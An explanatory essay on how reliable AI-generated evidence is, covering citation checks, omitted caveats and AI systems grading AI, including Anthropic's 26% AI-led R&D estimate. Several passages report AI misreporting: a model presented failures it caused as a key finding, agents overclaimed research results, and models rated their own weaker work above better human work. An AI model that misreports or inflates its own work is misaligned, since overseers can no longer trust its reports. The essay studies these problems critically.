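Retrieval adds a search. Software divides a collection of documents into passages, finds those most similar to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer based on them. This helps a great deal when the search finds the right passages. When it doesn't, the model may use something it learned in training instead, and the answer can look just as well sourced.

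A fixed list is much stricter. The software permits only certain outputs, such as the seven domains in the MIT tracker's taxonomy or the numbers of the supplied documents. Before the model makes each choice, the software sets the probability of everything off the list to zero and scales up the rest:

new probability of an option = old probability / total probability of all permitted options

If the software works, this constraint makes it impossible for the model to invent a source number, but the model can still choose a wrong label. Suppose that, without the constraint, a model would give a 90% probability to a category that isn't in the taxonomy, 6% to privacy, 3% to misinformation and 1% to discrimination. If only the last three are permitted, the probability of privacy becomes 0.06 / 0.10, or 60%. The label now looks fairly confident, even though the original probabilities strongly suggested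 that no permitted label fits. Adding "none of these" to the list should help, but the original classifier in the OWASP analysis had an "out of scope" option and never used it.

A different safeguard is to require the model to copy a passage from the source in support of each claim. Software then searches the source for exactly those words and rejects the claim if they aren't there. This blocks all invented quotations, but misleading ones can still pass. For example, "the training reduced losses" would pass even if the source's full sentence were "We found no evidence that the training reduced losses."

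Developers may also loosen the matching, because text extracted from PDF files often contains stray hyphens and line breaks. Looser matching can miss a change that reverses a sentence's meaning. For example, deleting "not" from a 20-word sentence leaves 95% of the original words.

| Constraint | Impossible if the software works | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only supplied text | Nothing | Invented sources, quotations and facts |
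| Retrieval before answering | Nothing | The same inventions, usually less often |
| Fixed list of labels or source numbers | A label or source that isn't on the list | A wrong label, or a real source credited with something it doesn't contain |
| Quotations matched word for word | A quotation that isn't in the source | A quotation out of context, or one that doesn't support the claim |

Systems can and probably should combine these, but no combination can make up for poor supplied text. For instance, the OECD monitor's model fills in a record from three news articles, so it can follow them faithfully and still repeat their mistakes.

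Copyright can also limit what people supply. Under the AI policy that ENISA (2026) adopted in April, staff may not put copyrighted scientific articles into AI tools without the necessary licence. The rule is reasonable, but it might lead a team without licences to supply only abstracts. A model restricted to abstracts can't report a qualification that appears only in the full article.

### A model with 200 real papers

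Suppose an official wants to know whether training helps bank staff recognise cloned voices. She gives a model 200 numbered papers, and the software lets it cite only those numbers, so it can't invent a paper.

In a trial described in Paper 87, trained staff recognised 70% of cloned voices on the day of the training, compared with 55% for untrained staff. Three months later there was no difference between the groups. The model could still go wrong in several ways.

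The model could write that training reduces losses from fraud and cite paper 87, which never measured losses. The official would notice the error if she read the paper.

The model could write that training raises recognition from 55% to 70%. Those numbers are correct, and a quotation containing them would pass the software's test. But the sentence would probably persuade her to pay for a course whose effect disappears within three months, and she would have to read beyond the quoted passage to learn that it does.

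Or it could describe paper 87 accurately, including the result after three months, and leave out papers 12 and 143, in which trained staff did worse than untrained staff. Every sentence and citation in the answer would be correct, and she would find the omission only by looking through papers the answer doesn't cite.

Retrieval can cause this last error before the model has written anything. Suppose ten of the 200 papers address the official's question, seven of them find some benefit and three don't, and the software passes five of the ten to the model. If it picks them at random, the chance that all five are favourable is:

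(number of ways to choose 5 from 7) / (number of ways to choose 5 from 10) = 21 / 252

If the search picked papers at random, the chance of a one-sided selection would be about 8%. Real searches aren't random. If she asks how well training works, papers that report a benefit may resemble her question more closely, which would raise that chance.

A model may also favour well-known authors when it chooses among real papers. Zhao and colleagues compared papers that contained invented references with similar papers that didn't. The genuine references in the first group tended to cite more productive and more highly cited researchers. The team calls this evidence suggestive, since the two groups' authors may differ in other ways. If models do have this bias, preventing invented references wouldn't remove it.

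### How often answers go beyond their sources

Early studies showed that retrieval had not solved the problem. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), a team led from Stanford, tested legal research tools after some vendors had promised that their products were hallucination-free. They posed about 200 legal questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its sources didn't support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve documents from legal databases, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without those databases did so 43% of the time. One tool described the legal test for abortion restrictions using a real Supreme Court case that the court had since overruled. A check for invented sources would not have caught this error.

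In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found one reason for such failures. They sorted questions by whether the supplied text contained enough information to answer them. Large models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemma, a smaller model, answered wrongly about 10% of the time with no text and 66% of the time with insufficient text. A partly relevant document seems to have made it more likely to guess.

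Both studies tested models that are now obsolete. Newer systems can search several times, open whole documents and look for what is missing, whereas many of the older ones answered from a single batch of passages. The error rates they found are therefore mostly of historical interest, although the same kinds of error have persisted.

The test most like policy work is *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), by Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about TikTok litigation and policy in the United States, then checked the answers sentence by sentence. About 40% of the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini contained at least one hallucination, compared with 13% from NotebookLM, which Google designed to answer from a user's own documents. Few errors involved invented names or numbers. More often, the tools added descriptions that the documents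 didn't support, or turned somebody's opinion into a general statement. An official who read such an answer could easily repeat a company's argument as fact.

Answers to medical questions had a similar problem. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the statements in models' answers with the sources the models cited. With web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The unsupported statements were therefore concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement had independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only about 17% of answers with five statements would have been fully supported, whereas just over half of GPT-4o's answers were.

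Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, do not necessarily cite more accurately. *DeepTRACE* (2025), by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, found that 40% to 80% of citations supported the statements they accompanied, depending on the system. The agents also tended to give one-sided answers to debated questions.

Popchanovska and colleagues found a somewhat better error rate, about 13%, for statements extracted from news articles. The Wilson interval runs from about 10% to 17%, but it doesn't account for mistakes by the model that did the judging.

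These figures can't be compared to show a trend, because some are percentages of answers, some of statements and others of citations. An answer with 20 statements has many more chances to fail than a single statement does. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so 30% or 40% is probably too pessimistic for an official who uses a good current tool.

Low error rates still add up in a long document. If a model gets 5% of its cited claims wrong, a briefing with 40 cited claims will contain two wrong ones on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Even with an error rate of 1%, the chance is 33%.

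### What summaries leave out

A summary has to leave things out, and an omission makes it wrong only if the missing part would have changed what the reader concluded.

Language models are particularly prone to dropping qualifications when they summarise a text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the evidence, such as a claim about patients in general based on a result for the people in one trial. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in this way in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for models as for human writers.

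Asking for accuracy did not prevent the problem, and the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones. All of those models are old now, so the pattern may not have continued. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that invents fewer papers will also keep more of the caveats.

Other omissions matter only to some readers. A meeting summary may report the decision accurately but leave out the objections. That could suit a manager who needs a list of tasks, but not an official who wants to know whether anyone warned about a risk. ETHOS gives a similar example from public consultations, where a summary might favour comments about convenience over those about environmental harm.

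The article advises checking each summary at the time of use, mainly because of omissions like these. Reading everything to do so would defeat the purpose of a summary, but the user has supplied the full text, so software can at least identify the passages that the summary didn't use. ETHOS considers asking a model to summarise those passages, but points out that the model could be confidently wrong about them too. The article prefers grouping the unused passages by subject and displaying them. An official reviewing consultation responses could then quickly skip a large group of greetings and notice a group of comments about carers' problems that the summary had ignored.

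Such a display would also help with the 200 papers, because it would show papers 12 and 143 among the unused ones. It wouldn't reveal papers that nobody had supplied. ETHOS suggests the idea as a design direction but reports no trial, so it isn't yet known how often it would help busy officials notice an important omission.

### What software can check cheaply

Software can easily find most invented references, so people who want to keep using language models have a good reply to the scandals these references have caused. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who examined ENISA's reports, told Der Spiegel that "all it would have taken was one click."

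If a report's authors checked 500 academic references using the steps from Zhao and colleagues' audit, the first search would probably leave about 25 without a match, and the cleaned-up search would leave about eight. A person could look those up in an hour or two. Official reports also cite many web pages. Software can test those links, and an archived copy can show whether a dead page ever existed.

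The strictness of the check matters. Three references in the HHS notices had titles that closely resembled those of real articles by the same authors. A lenient title search, like the one in the audit, might match them to the real articles and accept them. A strict check would compare the title, authors, journal and year and flag all three, but it would also flag real references with a misspelt name or the wrong year. Such false alarms were a good reason to be lenient with 111 million references, but a team writing a single report can tolerate some of them.

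The catalogues are becoming less reliable. When several papers cite the same invented title, Google Scholar may list it even though no such publication exists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Their method accepted a reference if Google Scholar consistently showed that several papers had cited the title, so it would have accepted an invented title that was cited often enough. A safer rule is to accept a reference only after finding the document itself, for example on the publisher's site, regardless of how many papers cite it.

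Even a perfect existence check would establish only that a source is real, so somebody still has to check whether it supports the claim. In the HHS case, three of the footnotes referred to real articles that were about something else. Zhao and colleagues think that real sources cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented ones, and much harder to detect.

Reading the sources is slow but feasible for an important report. At five minutes each, 500 references would take about 42 hours, or roughly one person's working week. A random sample of 60 would take five hours. If 5% of the references were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in the sample would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%, so a clean sample would be fairly good evidence that the true rate was below 5%. It would also be sensible to check every source behind a main conclusion, because one bad reference there can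 do more damage than ten in the background chapter.

ENISA's 2026 policy requires staff to acknowledge any use of AI and keep their prompts where possible, and it forbids using AI as the only method of analysing public data. People must also verify every public report before publication, including its references and footnotes, but the policy doesn't define verification. Staff could reasonably think that clicking each link is enough. That would have caught the dead links in 2025, but they would have to read a real paper to find out that it doesn't contain the finding credited to it.

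## When AI systems measure AI

Reading 500 sources takes one person a working week, so many organisations will be tempted to have a second AI system check the first one's work. This can be sound if evidence from outside the two systems could show that both were wrong. Regulators' files can provide such evidence for serious crashes involving self-driving cars, but the companies that build AI systems hold most of the evidence on how much AI research those systems now do.

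A measurement of AI is circular when it depends on AI systems that may share the faults or interests being measured. The cause can be a conflict of interest, as when a company's model rates that company's products. It can also be self-preference, which is a model's tendency to favour its own output, or mistakes that several models share. Circularity can also build up slowly, as later AI scans draw on AI-written papers and news. These problems distort evidence in different ways, so a test for one can easily miss the others.

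### A rater whose maker has a stake

The OECD monitor uses three OpenAI models, so when a newspaper reports that ChatGPT encouraged someone to harm himself, an OpenAI model classifies whether that was an incident. The MIT tracker uses Anthropic's Claude, which likewise classifies reports about Claude. Neither company runs the project that uses its model, but bias could arise without anyone intending it. For example, a company might train its model to describe lawsuits against the company cautiously, and that caution could carry over into how the model labels incidents.

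The company has a more direct stake when it also publishes the results. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymised transcripts of Claude's conversations, partly to measure how successful Claude had been. The June 2026 edition added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced.

Researchers could test whether OpenAI's model is lenient towards OpenAI by having it label two versions of 400 incident reports, one naming OpenAI and the other naming another company, with nothing else changed. Suppose the labels differ in 40 pairs, with the milder label going to OpenAI in 30 and to the other company in 10. If the name made no difference, a split at least that favourable to OpenAI would happen about once in 900 tests. The reports should be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model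 may identify the real company from the other details.

A second developer's model should label the same pairs, because names can change labels for reasons unrelated to a developer's stake. For example, a story about OpenAI is more likely to involve a chatbot. If the name changes every model's labels in the same way, the developer's stake is probably not the cause.

Even a real bias might change a total only slightly. If OpenAI's products are involved in 20 of every 100 incidents and its model wrongly drops two of those 20, the total falls by 2% and OpenAI's share falls from 20% to about 18%. That error would be tolerable for an official comparing this year with last year, but not for one deciding whether a particular company had broken a reporting rule.

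Researchers can also check a model's labels against records that no model wrote. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Anthropic compared a model's labels with telemetry, the data that software records automatically as people use it. Telemetry can show whether a program ran, so it could expose a model that labels failed sessions as successes. It is less useful for judging whether the program was any good.

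### Models that prefer their own work

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) describes models that scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could also distinguish their own text from other text with better-than-chance accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it grew as recognition improved.

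Those models are obsolete, but newer ones have a similar weakness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

This second result is more worrying for anyone who wants a model to grade AI, because the models ranked their own work above human work that was better. If they had favored their own work only when the alternatives were equally good, the damage would have been limited to close calls.

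The models may have favoured their own work for the qualities it tends to have, without recognising it as their own. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a graph from an earlier round of Epoch's tests that Claude Fable 5.1 had crammed with too much information, whereas an Epoch designer had made a clean, simple chart. A grader that took detail as a sign of quality would wrongly pick the crammed graph, whoever had made it.

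A grader from another developer should help if models recognise and favour their own work, but it won't help if models share a preference for crowded graphs. Suppose model A gives its own summaries an average of 8 out of 10 and model B's summaries 7, while people give both 7. Model A rates its own work one point higher than people do. If model B also gives A's summaries 8 and its own 7, the models share a preference. If B instead gives A's summaries 7 and its own 8, each model is favouring itself.

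A model can also miss its own mistakes without favouring its own output. Llama approved nearly all of the document-type labels it had produced for the Department for Business and Trade, though most were wrong, probably because it lacked the same information when checking as when labelling. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in a pilot experiment too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. If the same system had reviewed its report, it might well have kept that finding.

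### Votes among models that share mistakes

A vote among several models is better at removing one model's quirks when the models make their mistakes on different items.

Suppose three raters each give the wrong yes-or-no label to 20% of incidents. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 9.6%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single rater. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third raters add expense without improving accuracy.

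Real models probably fall in between. The middle row below assumes the three raters give the same answer on half the incidents and judge the other half independently.

| How the three raters err | All three agree | Majority label is wrong | Unanimous label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 52% | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| Together on half of the incidents | 76% | 15.2% | 13.7% |
| Always together | 100% | 20% | 20% |

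The more models make the same errors, the more often they agree and the less their agreement shows about their accuracy. Someone who saw three models agree on every incident might conclude that they were excellent, even if all three were wrong about the same fifth of the incidents. No one could detect this from the votes alone, because three perfect raters would also agree on everything.

Adding more models reduces error only up to a point if the models share mistakes. With nine independent models, the majority would be wrong only 2% of the time. If all nine always gave the same answer on half of the incidents and judged the rest independently, the majority would be wrong 11% of the time, and adding more models could not bring that below 10%.

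Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to have more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. So although better models make fewer mistakes, their remaining mistakes may be harder for another good model to catch.

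Lambros and Wilson used a vote among models from three developers to categorise incidents, but only about one in eight of the incidents placed in one category belonged there. Lambros and Wilson attribute this to the category's narrow definition, which is easy to confuse with a neighbouring one. All the models had the same definitions and incident text, so they could make the same mistake without sharing a training history.

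A gold set can show how much models' errors overlap. If two models are each wrong on 20% of 500 incidents and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about 20 of the incidents. If they are both wrong on 60, a vote that assumes independent errors will overstate the certainty of its result. Some of the overlap could come from incidents that are hard for everyone, but that doesn't make the vote any more reliable.

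Votes are still useful for deciding which incidents people should read. In the middle row of the table, the models disagree on 24% of incidents. Reading all of these would correct about a third of the wrong majority labels. The other two thirds are on incidents where the models agree, so people also need to read a random sample of those incidents.

### AI-written papers in the literature

Literature maps often draw on arXiv, which on 1 October 2026 limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152.

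These numbers can't show how many of the papers AI wrote, and a thin paper can still be correct. But maps of the literature usually count papers, which is a problem because AI has made papers much easier to produce than experiments.

Suppose a map covers 20 studies of whether warning labels help people recognise deepfakes, and 12 of them (60%) find a benefit. Thirty new papers then discuss the same few famous experiments, and 25 of them repeat that labels work. The map now contains 37 favourable papers out of 50 (74%), although nobody has tested another label. A model that summarises the map may report growing support, and somebody may cite that summary in the next review.

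Zhao and colleagues found in Google Scholar's listings that invented references have already been through this loop. News outlets could use AI to rewrite one agency story in several ways. The OECD monitor would count each version as a separate account in its vote across articles, and the varied wording would make the copying harder for software to detect.

Self-preference could make this worse. A screening model that favors AI-written prose may rank a thin AI-written abstract above a better human-written one. Researchers could test this by having a model rewrite human-written abstracts without changing their content, then checking whether the screening model ranks them higher.

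A map's makers could check whether feedback has distorted it by counting experiments and datasets as well as papers, and by tracing each main claim to its first measurement. If 37 favourable papers lead back to five experiments, readers should know that. Excluding everything AI wrote would be a mistake, since some of it, such as the mostly AI-written *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, reports new results.

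### The prompt changes in the MIT pilot

In the MIT pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed five changes to the instructions for EU risk level and then scored highest with all five in place. This was less circular than it looks, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared every model's labels with the consensus of two people, so Opus didn't grade the results. Opus had also been one of the two strongest models before the instructions changed, so writing the changes can't fully explain its lead.

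Reusing the same ten incidents would have been a problem no matter who wrote the changes. Having an AI write them adds a second problem, because Opus may have written clarifications that suit Opus, for instance by relying on distinctions that it already makes and other models don't.

A small experiment could test for this. A person, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 (the other strong model) would each write a set of clarifications, and both models would label new incidents once with each set. If each model did best with its own clarifications, the comparison would favor whichever model wrote them. If both did best with Opus's, that would suggest Opus had written better clarifications.

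The second outcome would be good news for the tracker, but scores can't show whether the clarifications correctly interpret the categories taken from the EU's AI Act. Because the Initiative plans to relabel the whole archive with the adapted instructions, someone who knows the Act should read the clarifications. There are only five, so this would be one of the quickest human checks available in the project.

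### Anthropic's estimate of AI-led research

Governments have a strong interest in knowing how much of the work of building AI systems is already done by AI systems, because AI that improves AI could make progress too fast for regulators to follow. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated, from ratings by the company's own models, that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and none of it was fully autonomous, as the headline of EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) states.

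This measurement is circular in several ways, because Anthropic made the raters, employs the people whose work they rate and sells the system that gets the credit. However, Anthropic could benefit from either a high or a low figure. A high figure could impress investors and supports the case for pacing AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for. A low figure would make it easier to argue that the company's models remain below a level that requires stronger safeguards.

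A constant bias in Claude's favour can't explain the rise to 26% between February and August. If the same model had used the same instructions in both months and had wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been around 10% too. It was under 1%, so the rate of false credit then must have been about 1% or less.

A growing bias in the ratings could explain part of the increase. A newer rater might rate Claude's role more highly. Even an unchanged rater could overstate that role if Claude was writing much more of the plans, code and reports by August, because the rater might treat the volume of Claude's writing as evidence that Claude was in charge. A researcher who chose the question in a conversation would leave hardly any trace in the files.

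Claude's own account of the work is another possible source of error. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a new training technique and compared the results with a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A rater that reads such claims and believes them will overstate what AI achieved. (The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, since leading a task under supervision is much easier than making a discovery alone.)

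The best check would be to have the researchers involved rate a random sample of their work without seeing the model's answers. With 400 items, the margin of error on a share of 26% would be about plus or minus four percentage points. People from outside the team should rate some of the same items, because researchers may be reluctant to admit that Claude led their project, or may exaggerate its role to seem modern. Confirming the trend would require the same check on the February sample.

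Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have the evaluators monitor measures such as this one. They could run that test.

### What outside evaluators could check

An early example shows both the value and the limits of such access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

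The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores. It grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but is very uncertain about that share.

A doubling of research speed can't confirm that Claude's share of the work is 26%, because it would also be compatible with 10% or 50%. If 26% were a share of working time, and Claude had done its part instantly while contributing nothing to the rest, research would have gone 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, and non-AI factors may have contributed, which could explain the rest of the speedup.

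Counting hours gives another answer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. On that measure, agents accounted for about 86% of the hours across the company. An official who asks how much of the work AI does could hear 86%, 26% or, if the question is about fully autonomous research, none.

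METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could speed up other developers, is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. In September, Anthropic had proposed this as one of the three things to measure for the public.

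METR took no payment from Anthropic but did receive free use of AI, mostly for analysing data. If the AI was Claude, a model with a stake in the answer also helped with the outside check. This is a minor concern for calculations that METR can rerun, but a larger one for any summaries of interviews or documents.

A company's stake can also affect how it reports a result, even if no model used in the measurement is biased. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been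 more informative.

### How the 26% figure reached the policy debate

EconoTimes reported the 26% alongside the doubts of Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who thinks that four conditions for models to build improved successors remain unmet. Others have used Anthropic's numbers to argue that little time is left. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a forecast by Benjamin Todd that appears to extend the same series. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.) Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to automating it by the end of that year. He calls the input "Anthropic's internal AI R&D data", a description that omits the fact that models supplied the ratings.

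The forecast is sensitive to both the shape of the curve and the ratings. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points (a straight line in the log-odds) reaches 50% in October 2026. If the true August figure were 15% and lenient raters had inflated it to 26%, the corrected straight line would not reach 50% until November 2027. Todd may have had more than two points, but more points from the same raters wouldn't remove a growing bias.

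Mowshowitz also urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. He bases this mainly on METR's findings, with Todd's forecast as support. This is a reasonable use of uncertain evidence, because the subpoena is meant to gather more evidence. Using the forecast to set the date a law takes effect would require much more reliable ratings.

Anthropic's safeguards also depend on such measures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a measurement is near a threshold, a modest error in the ratings can change whether a company has to act.

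### Which questions have an independent check

Defenders of AI raters can fairly argue that using them to measure AI isn't circular if people check their output against independent evidence. Few people would object to a model reading crash reports just because the car's software is also AI. The argument is stronger for some research questions than for others.

| Policy question | Possible independent check | Main weakness of the check |
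|---|---|---|
| How many serious crashes involve self-driving cars? | Crash reports filed with regulators | Reporting rules differ between places and change over time |
| How often do courts penalise lawyers for citing invented cases? | Court records | They omit inventions that nobody noticed |
| How common are sexual deepfakes? | Surveys and platform data | Victims may not know, and platforms choose what to release |
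| Are severe AI incidents becoming more common? | Gold labels by experts | Experts often disagree about severity |
| How much AI research does AI lead? | Blind ratings, staff time and spending records | Companies hold nearly all the evidence |
| Which early signs will matter in ten years? | A parallel scan by people | Both scans may miss the same signs |

The upper rows are easier because someone outside the AI system recorded an event for another purpose. A model could extract crash reports badly, but an analyst can recount from the original filings. Even then, a record is useful only for checking what it covers, so crash filings can't show whether a newspaper database has the right number of deepfake scams.

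Human severity labels are independent only if people assign them before seeing the model's answer. In RiskNet, experts started from pre-filled labels, so comparing the model with their labels partly compares it with itself. Blind labeling avoids this problem, but when two experts disagree about the same report, their compromise is a weak standard for judging the model. Researchers can still test whether the model rates one developer more leniently than another by comparing its ratings of two versions of a report that differ only in the developer named.

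Asking people about their own work isn't necessarily better than asking a model. METR (2026) examined a survey of Anthropic's staff in an earlier risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. People may also be wrong about a project in the same way as a model, particularly if they learned about the project from the model's summary.

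AI systems will measure AI more often as agents produce more than people can read. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents wrote. People can check a random sample, but an employee's general sense of who led a project will increasingly come from the agents' own reports.

Other measures do not use ratings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. An accountant can verify spending without judging who led a project. None of these measures the same thing as the 26% figure, but if Anthropic's raters reported a steep rise in AI-led research while the capital share of spending and researchers' use of time barely changed, there would be good reason to examine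 the ratings.

Outsiders can't make most of these comparisons today. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. A government that wants to rely on such figures could require companies to keep the rated items, the instructions and the model versions, and to let an outside evaluator draw the sample. The evaluator would need to publish only the error rate and how it was measured, so companies could keep their trade secrets private.
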